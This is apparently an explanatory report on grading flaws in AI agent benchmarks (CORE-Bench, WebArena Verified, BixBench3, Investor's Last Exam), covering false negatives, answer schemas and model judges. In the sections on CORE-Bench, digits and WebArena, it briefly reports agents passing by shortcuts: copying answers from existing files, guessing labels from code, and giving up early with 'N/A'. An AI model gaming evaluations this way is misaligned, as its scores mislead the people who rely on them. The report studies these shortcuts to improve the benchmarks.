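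### From 42% to 95% in December 2025

In November 2025, the benchmark's developers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent, their standard scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told the developers about several grading errors. After checking his results, they announced a score of 95% on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The task counts below are calculated from the percentages on their leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

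| Scaffold | Grading | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Automatic | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

The new scaffold accounts for the rise from 42% to 78%, since the model and the grader stayed the same. The rest of the 53-point difference came from corrections to the benchmark. The whole difference can't be credited to Claude Code, because the leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score only for the Claude Code run, and the same faults may have caused some of CORE-Agent's correct answers to be marked wrong.

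The scaffold's effect also depended on the model. Under automatic grading, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4's from 33% to 47%, but lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. The developers were unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might hold stronger models back. When Nadgir and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on v1.1, the gap between the scaffolds was only three tasks out of 39. The tasks, the grader and some of the agents' settings differed from the 2025 runs, so it is hard to tell why the gap shrank.

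The developers regraded eight tasks as correct. In some, the three manual runs had been identical and the grader had penalised tiny floating-point differences. Others were underspecified, and the grader had rejected a valid interpretation. The developers also removed one task because its code had to download a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

These counts do not match the final score. Claude Code had passed 35 tasks, so turning eight failures into passes would make 43. If the removed task had been another failure, the result would be 43 of 44, or 97.7%. The leaderboard score is 95.5%, or 42 of 44, which agrees with the developers' statement that two tasks still failed. Either the removed task had originally counted as a pass, or one of the eight regraded tasks had already passed.

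The developers promised to publish the bugs and fixes, and Nadgir and colleagues did so in June 2026. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks: seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable, three had faulty or unclear questions, and one had a wrong reference answer. The list groups errors by type, so readers can't use it to confirm which eight tasks the developers regraded in December.

Nadgir and colleagues also examined answers that the grader had marked right. In 20 tasks, an agent could get the answer from an existing file instead of reproducing the paper. They removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten, which left 39 tasks in v1.1.

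### Digits, colours and labels

Mohl and colleagues found similar problems when they ran the Inspect Evals version of CORE-Bench. They used language models to search agents' transcripts for flaws and had people check a sample. The questions did not specify the number of significant digits, which caused correct answers to fail. When a question asked for the colour of a line and the reference answer was "blue", the grader rejected "light blue" and hex codes (six-character colour codes) for a matching shade.

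An agent that reads the plotting code might naturally answer with a hex code, whereas a person who looks at the figure would write "blue". Rejecting the hex code penalises the agent for finding the same fact in a different way. "Light blue" is harder to judge, because it could be wrong if the figure also has a darker blue line.

Some questions in v1.1 have more than one correct answer for other reasons. In one, the figure's label for a group differs from the group's actual name. Another asks for the colour of a line that appears in two plots in different colours. Nadgir and colleagues changed the grader to accept both answers in each case.

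Agents can also pass some of these questions by guessing, even under exact matching, because there are few plausible answers. Mohl and colleagues saw models correctly report a p-value as "<0.05" without completing the analysis. In the task about the blue line, an agent skipped the required scripts and read both labels in the plotting code. Nadgir and colleagues point out that an agent could then guess which label belonged to the blue line from the plotting library's default order of colours.

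After the corrections, few failures came from the form of the answer. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to help classify 56 failures from ten runs on v1.1. Two involved precision or rounding, and one was a format mismatch. In the largest group, with 18 failures, the agent had calculated or reported the wrong quantity. In December 2025, by contrast, the developers had traced most of Claude Code's ten failures to the grader or the question.

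### Why the errors appeared so late

The best agents scored about 20% on CORE-Bench Hard when the benchmark was new. Many failed while installing software, so they never produced an answer that could expose a fault in the grader. The developers also did not foresee that stronger agents would solve some tasks by correct methods slightly different from their own.

A weak agent would reveal few of the grader's errors. As a rough calculation, suppose the grader wrongly rejects correct work on 8 of 44 tasks. An agent that can complete nine tasks, chosen at random, would have correct work rejected on one or two of them, out of about 37 failures in total. An agent that can complete 42 tasks would have correct work rejected on seven or eight, which would be most of its failures. The developers concluded that automatic grading had been adequate up to a score of about 80%, but that people needed to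 check the tasks that remained unsolved.

Correcting a grader makes new scores more accurate but harder to compare with old ones, which worried the developers. Their leaderboard still ranks the Claude Code run by its automatic score of 77.8% and gives the corrected figure in brackets. The same model and scaffold scored 89.7% on v1.1, below the 95.5% from December, even though v1.1's automatic grader is more lenient than the original. The tasks had also changed, so the lower score doesn't mean the agent had become worse at reproducing research.

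## WebArena and the move from text matching to a JSON schema

CORE-Bench gives its agents a list of required keys. WebArena originally let agents answer in their own words and left the grader to interpret the text. A later version, WebArena Verified, requires a JSON object with fixed fields and no longer uses a model to judge answers. This makes grading more predictable, but some tasks now measure something different. The main estimate of how many false negatives the change removes also comes from a single agent.

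For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a store management system, a discussion forum and the coding site GitLab, and wrote 812 tasks for agents to do on them. In some tasks the agent has to answer a question, in some it has to open a particular page, and in others it has to change something, such as by posting a message. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24% of a sample.

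### Three ways to match text

An agent finishes a WebArena task with the command `stop [answer]`. The prompt specifies that a text answer goes inside the brackets, but not how short it should be or how to write dates, units or lists. The closest it comes to specifying a format is a worked example in which the agent submits only a price, `$279.49`. The grader then applies one of three functions.

The function `exact_match` accepts only an answer identical to the reference, so it accepts a wrong text answer only if the reference is wrong. Zhou and colleagues use it where answers have a standard form, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations, "Samantha Jones". An agent that wrote "The customer is Samantha Jones" would fail. *AgentOccam* (2024), which tested a web agent on WebArena, lists a less obvious kind of false negative, caused by typos in some references. Capable models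 tend to correct such typos as they write, so the grader rejected the correct spelling.

`must_include` accepts any answer that contains the reference. When a task asks for a customer's name and email address, the grader checks for "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" separately, so the wording around them doesn't matter. It would still reject "Miller, Sean", but would accept a copy of the entire customer list, because both strings are in it.

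`fuzzy_match` uses GPT-4 to judge whether an answer means the same as the reference, so "2:58" can match "2h58min". GPT-4 labels each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" scores. *AgentOccam* reports that answers with more detail than the reference received zero because GPT-4 labeled them partially correct. Its revised prompt counts such answers as fully correct if the extra detail doesn't contradict the reference.

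The judge also accepted wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues describe a task that asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge marked it correct.

Zhou and colleagues checked the judge by hand on 40 examples and agreed with it on 39. They found that 49 of the 82 examples that needed the judge had a date or a duration as the answer. On 1,800 generated comparisons of dates and durations, GPT-4 made no mistakes. For most of these examples, then, a program that reads dates and times could have replaced the language model.

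Some WebArena tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop's website does not list. The expected answer is "N/A", so an agent can score on these tasks by giving up early. When the prompt told GPT-4 to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible, the model gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. The published percentages imply that, with this instruction, GPT-4 solved 12 more of the 36 impossible tasks and 34 fewer of the 776 feasible ones.

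### The audit and the new response format

In *WebArena Verified* (2025), El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues audited all 812 WebArena tasks. They fixed faulty graders, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring matching with comparisons that depend on the type of data. The software company ServiceNow publishes the benchmark and its documentation.

Every answer is now a JSON object with four fields. Two of the fields changed names between version 1.0.0 (ServiceNow, *Data Schema Changes*) and version 1.2.3 (ServiceNow, *WebArena-Verified*, 2026).

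| Current field | Earlier name | Content | Affects the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `task_type` | `action` | Retrieve, navigate or mutate (change data) | Yes |
| `status` | `status` | Success, or one of five error codes | Yes |
| `retrieved_data` | `results` | A list of answers for retrieval tasks; otherwise null | Yes |
| `error_details` | `error_details` | A short explanation of a failure | No |

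The summary table and examples in ServiceNow's *Agent Response Schema* use the field names `action` and `results`, but the code reference further down uses `task_type` and `retrieved_data`. A developer who followed the table could tell an agent to use the wrong keys, and a grader that required exact key names would then reject correct answers.

The `task_type` field should catch agents that have misunderstood the task. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of an agent that is asked for data and opens the right page but never retrieves anything. The original grader checked only the page and passed the agent. The new grader also requires the agent to report that it retrieved data.

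But the field also requires the agent's classification of the request to match the benchmark's. Zhou and colleagues list "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating" as a navigation task. An agent that opened the chair's page and reported its name could reasonably call this retrieval. If WebArena Verified kept that wording and classification, an agent that did so would fail despite having found the right chair.

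The `status` field replaces "N/A" with codes for five kinds of failure: the target does not exist, the site does not support the action, the user lacks permission, the input is invalid, or something unknown went wrong. The grader accepts only the expected code. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* argues that this discourages agents from giving up early, because a random guess at the code would be right only one time in five.

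However, an agent can correctly conclude that a task is impossible and still choose the wrong code. ServiceNow's own examples give different codes to two situations that many people would call permission problems. A user who lacks the administrator role needed to delete a project gets `PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR`, while a user whose role does not allow direct access to the billing page gets `ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR`.

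In `retrieved_data`, all items must have the same type, and objects in a list must have the same keys. Amounts and counts should be numbers rather than text. The explanation in `error_details` helps developers diagnose failures but does not affect grading.

For tasks that open a page or change data, the grader usually also checks a recording of the browser's network traffic. This lets researchers regrade old runs without restarting the websites, but it can reject an agent that reaches the right result in a different way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes this problem with an agent called Baya, which could leave a website in the correct state without sending the request the grader checked for. The paper therefore uses the new task wordings but keeps WebArena's older outcome checks for many tasks.

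### Task 107 and comparison by type

Task 107 shows how the output specification reaches the agent. The request asks for the monthly count of successful orders from May to December 2022. It then tells the agent to return a list of objects, each with a "month" field and a "count" field. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the task file stores this second sentence separately, and a template inserts it into the request. The agent therefore reads the required keys as part of the task. A response would begin like this, with invented counts:

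```
{"task_type": "RETRIEVE",
 "status": "SUCCESS",
 "retrieved_data": [
   {"month": "May", "count": 8},
   {"month": "June", "count": 13},
   ...
```

The grader normalises the values before it compares them. ServiceNow's *Evaluation Data Types* lists eleven types, each with its own rules. For currency, the grader handles symbols and separators. It converts dates to a standard form and distances to a common unit, reads durations such as "1h 30m", and compares map coordinates within a tolerance. Most types still require an exact match after normalisation, but the grader accepts many ways of writing the same value.

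ServiceNow shows a graded answer to task 108, which uses the same template for January to May 2023. The agent wrote "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the grader converted these to "january", "february" and "march", and the count 12 to 12.0. The normalised answer matched the reference, so the inconsistent month names did not affect the grade. The output includes the values before and after normalisation, which makes normalisation bugs easier to find.

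These rules apply only to values, so an agent that wrote `orders` instead of `count` would still fail. That failure would be fair in task 107, because the request names the key. But ServiceNow's guide prints the request for task 108 without the sentence about fields. An agent that received only that wording would have to guess both keys, and the check would enforce a requirement the agent was never given.

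Task 107 is also still somewhat ambiguous, because the request does not specify whether a month with no orders belongs in the list or which orders count as "successful". A JSON schema cannot settle these questions because they concern the content of the answer.

### Questions rewritten to suit the grader

Normalisation could replace the judge for dates and durations, but it could not grade open-ended answers, so ServiceNow changed the questions. One task was originally worded, "What are the main criticisms of this product? Please extract the relevant sentences." The new version is "List all review titles with 2 stars or below for this product."

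The new question is much easier to check because the shop's data determines the correct list. A program can grade the answer, and two people who looked it up should agree. With the original question, careful readers could disagree about which criticisms were the main ones, where a relevant sentence began and how many to include. A strict grader would therefore penalise reasonable answers that differed from the choices of the person who wrote the reference answer.

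The original task required an agent to read the reviews, recognise complaints and decide which ones mattered most, whereas the rewritten task requires it to find the reviews, filter them by rating and copy their titles. The two answers may have little in common, because a three-star review can contain the most useful criticism of a product, while a one-star review may complain only about late delivery. A title such as "Disappointed" would be correct under the new wording, but a shopper could not learn from it what was wrong.

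The rewritten task therefore measures a narrower skill more reliably. That skill is still useful, and an agent may have to look through several pages of reviews to make a complete list. But a high score on the new task is weak evidence that an agent can summarise opinions, and comparing it with a score on the old task would be misleading.

Even a specification that only sets the answer format can narrow a task. Task 10 is to find the full address of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. Agents interpreted "full address" differently, so version 1.0.0 specified fields for the name, state and zip code. This removes the ambiguity, but an agent no longer has to find the street or town.

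ServiceNow illustrates the old problem with a long answer from an agent on the leaderboard. The agent gave the address of Buffalo-Niagara International Airport down to the county and said it was the only such airport. ServiceNow's sample answer in the new format lists two airports, including Niagara Falls International Airport. If that sample is right, the agent's answer was incomplete as well as hard to parse, and a better format would not have made it correct.

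### The reported fall in false negatives

El Hattami and colleagues report that WebArena Verified "reduces false negatives by approximately 11%" on the baseline agent they evaluated. Read literally, this is a modest improvement, because the new grader would still reject about 89 of every 100 correct answers that the original rejected. If it instead means that the false-negative rate fell by 11 percentage points, the improvement is much larger.

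Under either reading, the figure may not apply to other agents. An agent that usually gives a bare answer would have lost little under the old matchers, while one that answers in full sentences would have lost more. The figure also combines the effects of every change, including corrected references and reworded tasks, so it does not show how much the JSON schema contributed.

### A human audit of the original grader

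*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about the original grader's errors. Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a subset of WebArena, in four settings with a limit of either 15 or 25 actions. The scaffold kept a written memory of the agent's progress in every setting, and in two of them the agent also received guides to procedures on the websites.

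People then reviewed the runs that the grader had failed, so their corrections could only raise the scores. They counted a run as successful only if the recorded evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements, and the agent's statement that it had finished was not enough.

| GPT-5.5 setting | Original successes | After review | Recovered | Recovered as share of corrected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
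| Memory, 15 actions | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 9 (5.45 points) | 15.5% |
| Memory and guides, 15 actions | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 12 (7.27 points) | 19.7% |
| Memory, 25 actions | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 14 (8.49 points) | 24.6% |
| Memory and guides, 25 actions | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 12 (7.27 points) | 19.0% |

The reviewers found that 47 of the 468 runs graded as failures, about one in ten, had succeeded. Some of these runs may be of the same task, since the grader could have rejected it in several settings.

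The errors also affected comparisons between settings. The agent without guides was originally credited with six fewer successes with a limit of 25 actions than with 15. After review, the difference was one task. With a limit of 15 actions, the guides made no difference in the original scores but added three successes in the corrected ones. Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and neither corrected gain from the guides was statistically significant, so these changes are better evidence about the grader than about the value of guides.

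Only some of the recovered successes were format failures. The review rules allowed corrections for equivalent answers in a different format, harmless additional text, and lists in a different order when the task did not specify an order. They also allowed corrections when the grader had missed a successful change to a website, which is unrelated to answer format.

A third cause, which is harder to classify, is that the agent sometimes reached a valid result but then issued a stop or answer command that the grader could not accept. Task 35, for example, asks for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. GPT-5.5 had found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by its fourth step, but it then wrote its final command in invalid forms. A JSON schema for the answer would not prevent this failure, because the fault was in the command that delivers the answer. A validator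 that returned a clear error might help the agent correct the command.

Gan and colleagues do not break down the 47 successes by cause. The 5.45 to 8.49 points are the total effect of the false negatives they found, so the share due to format failures is unknown. The audit also does not test WebArena Verified. Its normalisation should accept many of the equivalent formats, but an agent could still lose credit for putting explanatory text in a field that should contain only a name.

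### Deterministic comparison or a model judge?

ServiceNow removed the judge mainly to make scores more stable and reproducible. A judge's verdicts can vary between runs, and changing its prompt can change scores even when the agents stay the same. Anyone with the code can check a program's verdicts. WebArena Verified also records checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the grader or the tasks, so readers can tell whether two scores come from the same version.

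Model judges are attractive mainly because they can handle free wording. *Surfer 2* (2025) evaluates its agent on WebArena this way, using the majority verdict of five GPT-4.1 judges on the final output. Voting reduces the effect of random variation between verdicts, but it doesn't help when all five judges make the same mistake.

In earlier comparisons, some model judges came closer to human grading than rules did. *An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared success rates on several web benchmarks. Official rule-based grading differed from human grading by 9.8 percentage points on average, and the paper's own GPT-4o judge differed by 5.9. The same method with o4-mini differed by 10.5 points, more than the rules did, because it rejected too many successful runs.

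*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) used deterministic graders similar to WebArena's on tasks with websites from different eras. A strong agent produced training examples in 768 runs, and the graders agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of them, or all but about one. But the agent had human-checked plans to follow, and 757 of the runs succeeded. A grader that passed every run would have agreed with the judge almost as often, so the result does not show how well the two methods agree on failed or doubtful runs.

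In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement on a harder set of cases. They compared two older agents, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on 300 tasks from four benchmarks, including WebArena. Claude led by 10.67 percentage points (32 tasks) when human experts labeled the runs, but by only 0.67 points (two tasks) when the benchmarks' own graders scored the same runs. Since the tasks came from four benchmarks, the result does not show how much WebArena's matchers contributed to the discrepancy.

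Model judges came closer to the experts, but their results depended on the question. Claude's lead was 8.33 points when Wang and colleagues asked a judge called Astra whether each task had probably succeeded, but 1.33 points when they asked whether the record supported success. The stricter question lowered Claude's score more because its runs more often left the outcome uncertain. When Astra could call runs unresolved, it did so for 23.2% of Claude's and 12.7% of Qwen's. Claude's lead also shrank with two other judges, but by less, and some of those reductions could have been due to chance.

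Deterministic comparison is therefore easier to justify when a question has a definite answer and the request states its format. Most of the answers that WebArena sent to its judge were dates and durations, which a program can compare reliably. For open-ended questions, a benchmark without a judge has to drop the question or replace it with a narrower one, as happened with the product reviews. A benchmark with a judge can keep the original question, but the verdict then depends on the model, the prompt and the standard of proof.

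The different repairs have also made WebArena scores difficult to compare, because two agents could get the same score on quite different tests. The team that tested Baya gave each agent credit if it satisfied any grader suited to how it worked. *AgentOccam* used corrected references and a more lenient judge, *Surfer 2* used a vote among five judges, and WebArena Verified uses typed comparison on partly rewritten tasks.

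## BixBench3: exact column names and a changed ranking

WebArena Verified requires a few named fields in each answer, while a data-analysis benchmark can require whole tables with exact column names. The company Edison Scientific released such a benchmark, *BixBench3*, in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 ranked seventh of the 13 models tested, largely because it broke the required format on three of the 20 tasks. It ranked second when those tasks were removed for every model. Neither rank shows how well it did the biology on those three tasks, and nobody seems to have corrected the column names in its files and regraded them.

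### Twenty studies and 138 files

Each task comes from a published study in computational biology. The agent receives the study's raw data (67 GB on average), a research objective and instructions on methods. It has up to 24 hours to produce 4 to 14 data files, such as a table of how active each gene was in each sample. The grader compares these files with the ones from the original study. The 20 tasks require 138 files in total. Each model attempted each task once, and an average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

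The prompt requires the agent to write each file "to the exact relative path given" and to use "the exact column names listed when names are given". If the task describes a column without naming it, the agent can choose a descriptive name. The prompt then gives each file's path and format, what a row represents, and the required columns.

Task 19, on gene regulation in a species of worm, shows how much the agent has to copy. One of its 14 files, `outputs/mrna_normalized_counts.csv`, has 11 required columns. Three of them, `N2_rep_1`, `N2_rep_2` and `N2_rep_3`, hold the samples from the normal strain, N2. Another of the task's files requires `WT_rep_1` and so on for the same strain, where WT stands for "wild type". An agent that used the same names in both files would therefore get some columns wrong in one of them.

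### How the grader scores a file

The grader uses up to four measures, depending on what the file contains. The first three below apply to an ordinary table of numbers.

- Row F1 measures whether the file has the right rows, such as the right genes. It equals 2 × matching names ÷ (required names + supplied names), so both missing and extra rows lower it.
- Column F1 does the same for the columns.
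- Lin's concordance correlation coefficient measures how closely the numbers agree with the reference, with 1 for perfect agreement. Unlike ordinary correlation, it penalises differences in scale. If the reference values are 1, 2 and 3 and the agent reports 2, 4 and 6, the ordinary correlation is 1 but Lin's coefficient is only 0.36.

Other measures cover genome regions and category labels such as cell types. The grader multiplies the measures that apply, and the file passes if the product is at least 0.8. A missing or unreadable file scores zero. The task score is the share of files that pass, and a model's overall score is its average over the 20 tasks.

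Because the scores are multiplied, a file can fail the 0.8 threshold even when each score is above it. For example, a file that scores 0.9 on each of three measures fails because the product is 0.73.

To see what a wrong column name costs, suppose a task requires a table of 1,000 genes with six columns of measurements. The agent lists every gene and gets every value right, but renames two columns. Four names match, so column F1 is

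2 × 4 ÷ (6 + 6) = 0.67.

If the grader compares values only in the columns it can match, the other two measures are both 1, so the file scores 1 × 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 and fails. The next table shows how the result changes with the number of renamed columns.

| Columns renamed | Column F1 | File score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pass |
| 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Pass |
| 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Fail |
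| 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 | Fail |

An agent could not avoid a lower score by including every column twice, once under each name. Six of its 12 names would match, so the same formula would again give a column F1 of 0.67.

### How the developers chose 0.8

The threshold comes from expert ratings of 25 files that the model GLM 5.2 produced. The developers chose files that covered the range of scores, and experts in the field rated each one from 1 (a failed reproduction) to 5 (a faithful one). A rating of 4 meant the file differed from the original in ways that did not overturn its main interpretation. Files rated 4 or 5 had an average score of 0.80, so the developers used that as the threshold.

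The ratings and scores had a rank correlation of 0.76, which suggests the score is a reasonable guide to expert opinion. But an average is a questionable pass mark, because some of the files used to calculate it will usually fall below it. Suppose four files that the experts considered good enough scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60. Their average is 0.80, so two of the four would fail. The developers could instead have chosen the threshold whose results matched the experts' judgments on the most files.

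Twenty-five files from one model may also include few examples of the mistakes other models make. The definition of a 5 allows differences that are "cosmetic or too small to affect interpretation". An expert might therefore give a 5 to a table with perfect values and clear but unapproved column names, even though the grader could score that table at zero.

The developers also used the experts' feedback to refine the prompts and grading of the tasks concerned. This may have helped GLM 5.2 slightly, if the changes removed ambiguities that had particularly affected it.

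### Why the tasks prescribe methods

A correctly formatted file can still differ from the published one if the agent analysed the data in another valid way, so the developers had to prescribe methods as well as formats. They explain that without this guidance, an agent could score poorly for choosing a sound method whose output had a different format or scale.

The instructions for task 19 name the programs for each step, often with version numbers, and give the exact settings for the one that cleans the raw data. They also fix the direction of every comparison, so that a positive number means higher activity in the mutant worms than in the normal ones. A biologist could reasonably calculate the comparison the other way round, but that would reverse every sign, and the grader would find almost no agreement.

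Edison Scientific acknowledges in its summary of *BixBench3* that this precision "comes at the expense of flexibility". The benchmark measures whether an agent can carry out a given plan, not whether it can choose a good one. WebArena's rewritten question about product reviews narrowed its task in a similar way. Because the published files are the reference, an agent can also lose credit for being right where the original study was wrong.

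### Claude Opus 5's column names

Task 5 comes from a study of plant immunity. Its specification includes column names such as `col0_gene_id` and `col0_tpm`, where TPM is a measure of gene activity. Opus 5 instead used the names of plant strains, such as `Col-0` and `Ct-1`. The grader found no columns with the required names, so it treated those columns as missing. Opus 5 also broke the specified format on tasks 19 and 20. According to the dataset page for *BixBench3*, the three tasks require 28 of the 138 files.

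The developers recalculated every model's average without these three tasks. The last column below is worked out from the two published averages.

| Model | All 20 tasks | Without tasks 5, 19 and 20 | Average on those three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.480 (first) | 0.458 (first) | about 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.406 (seventh) | 0.455 (second) | about 0.13 |

There is a good case for the lower score. The prompt stated the names in full, and the developers report that most other models did not make these errors. A scientist's own software would also fail if it looked for `col0_tpm` and found `Col-0` instead. Some column names also carry information that a reader needs. In task 19, `log2FC_tm1452_vs_wt` identifies the mutant strain and the direction of the comparison, which a shorter name might leave unclear. The agent's tools did not include a validator to report missing names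 before grading, but the agent could have written its own check.

The case against requiring exact column names is that the score then doesn't measure what it is supposed to. The developers interpret GPT 5.6 Sol's 0.48 as the share of its files with the same biological meaning as the originals. Opus 5's 0.406 can't be read that way, because a table with renamed columns can keep its meaning. A plant biologist would probably recognise `Col-0` at once, but the grader gives a misnamed column the same credit as a missing one.

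The 0.406 is therefore a fair strict score but a poor estimate of the content score. It is reasonable to use when choosing a model whose files must go straight into other software, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Opus 5 can analyse biological data.

In task 5, Opus 5 may have omitted some of the required gene identifiers as well as renaming the columns. The specified names suggest two columns per strain, one for gene identifiers and one for activity, but Opus 5's labels contain only the strain names, so it may have written a single column for each strain. The developers describe the error only as a replacement of names, so someone would have to inspect the files to check.

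### Dropping tasks or regrading files

Removing the three tasks for every model still favours the model whose failures were used to choose them. Suppose two equally good models each pass 10 of 20 tasks, and we drop three that the first model failed. The first model now has 10 passes out of 17, or 59%. The second probably passed one or two of the dropped tasks, so its score stays near 50%, about nine points behind.

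Removing the three tasks lowered GPT 5.6 Sol's overall score from 0.480 to 0.458, because it had averaged about 0.60 on them. Opus 5 had scored very low on all three, so its overall score rose by 0.049. The removal also excluded any mistakes Opus 5 had made in its analysis of those tasks, while other models' format failures on the remaining 17 tasks still counted.

Opus 5 would rank lower if it had instead scored 0.455 on the three tasks, the same as its average on the others. Its score over all 20 would then also be 0.455. That would put it fifth, behind GPT 5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored between 0.460 and 0.480 on the full set. It would have needed about 0.56 on the three tasks to come second and about 0.62 to come first. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 0.60 on them, so scores in this range were possible, but this doesn't show that Opus 5's files were good enough to earn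 one.

The gap between 0.455 and 0.458 is also too small to rank the two models. Over 17 tasks, it is about 0.05 of a task. That is less than one file is worth even in a task with 14 files, so Opus 5 would have come first if it had passed one more file.

With only one attempt per task, luck could easily produce this 0.3-point gap. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show that leaderboards tend to overstate the scores of top-ranked models, because a model often ranks first partly through luck. Across 14 benchmarks, they corrected the top score by about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

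Excluding tasks is easier to defend when the tasks themselves are faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removes tasks that an audit flagged as ambiguous or broken and calculates how every model's score changes. Removing them raised the average score on all five benchmarks. In BixBench3, by contrast, the developers attributed the problem to Opus 5's failure to follow instructions and did not report a fault in the three tasks.

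A better test would keep all 20 tasks and regrade Opus 5's existing files after changing `Col-0` and the other labels to the specified names. The data and the grader would stay the same, so any file with wrong values would still fail. The difference between the old and new scores would show how much Opus 5 lost because of column names, without repeating hours of analysis. Its score on the three tasks could range from the present 0.13 to a perfect score, putting its overall score between 0.406 and 0.537.

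*Grading the Grader* (2026) shows why it is useful to grade the same output twice. In one case, a data-analysis agent correctly calculated 0.61 but also printed a preview of a 55-column table. The extra numbers interfered with parsing, so the strict grader marked the answer wrong. A more lenient model judge found 0.61 in the same output and accepted it.

For regrading to be fair, the person who renames the columns should rely on the agent's labels and the written description of methods that every task requires. Matching each column to the reference column with the most similar values would be easier, but it could also correct real mistakes. For example, if an agent had swapped the normal and mutant samples, the matching would swap them back.

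The same repairs should apply to all 13 models, since others may have lost files in the same way. The developers could start with the runs that GPT 5.5 tagged for breaking the output format when they had it review every run.

Edison Scientific does not appear to have published a regraded score. At the end of November 2026, the online leaderboard for *BixBench3* still listed Opus 5 at 0.406. The model had fallen to 13th of 20 as newer ones were added, and Gemini 4 Argon led with 0.523.

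## Investor's Last Exam: a submission tool and two scores

Unlike BixBench3, *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) has a validator and reports both a strict score and a content score. The benchmark tested eleven AI systems on 86 investment research assignments, such as forecasting a company's revenue, reconciling figures from several filings or recommending whether to hold a share. Agents had two hours per assignment and could use only documents from before a cutoff date.

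Programs score the numerical parts of each answer, and GPT-6 Astra, which is also one of the eleven systems tested, judges the rest. The two scores differ for only five systems, but the difference moves one of them from third place to eighth. For four of the five, the answers that did not count toward the strict score were about as good as those that did.

### What the tool checks

An agent submits its answer by calling a tool named `submit_answer`. The task message lists the required fields, and the tool checks the call against them.

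| Deliverable | Tasks | Required form |
|---|---|---|
| Structured analysis | 41 | A non-empty summary, and an object with the fields that the question specifies |
| Research report | 37 | One non-empty piece of text |
| Price forecast, or ranking of shares by return or volatility | 8 | One positive number in the field `forecast_close_usd`, or a list with every share in a fixed set exactly once |

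The structured analysis is by far the easiest part to get wrong. The agent can add optional lists of evidence, calculations and files, and each item has its own fields. An item of evidence, for example, needs a document reference, a location, an excerpt and the claim it supports. Any file the answer mentions must exist in the agent's workspace. An agent that documents its work thoroughly therefore has more chances to break a rule than one that leaves the lists out.

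The tool checks only the format of the answer. If it finds errors, it returns them with the number of attempts left. The agent's instructions in the prompt are to correct the errors and resubmit. A third rejection ends the task.

### Two rankings from the same answers

Under strict evaluation, an answer scores zero unless the tool accepted it. Answer-based evaluation, the default, applies the same criteria to the last available answer. This answer is the accepted submission if there is one, and otherwise the contents of the last rejected call. If the agent never called the tool, its final message counts as the answer. A run that left no answer scores zero in both modes.

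| System | Answer-based score | Rank | Strict score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1 | 1 | 68.1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.9 | 2 | 62.7 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.0 | 3 | 53.0 | 8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 62.3 | 4 | 62.3 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 62.1 | 5 | 62.1 | 4 |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.4 | 6 | 47.7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.3 | 7 | 59.3 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.2 | 8 | 58.2 | 6 |
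| Step 5 Preview | 55.1 | 9 | 34.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.6 | 10 | 54.6 | 7 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 42.6 | 11 | 40.9 | 10 |

Opus 5.5 keeps second place, but its lead over GLM 5.3 shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.4. Qwen 3.8 27B climbs three places without gaining a point. The submission rule affects DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rank more than the choice of judge does. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the judge, Astra, with GPT-OSS-120B, Flash only moved from third to second.

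### The quality of the lost answers

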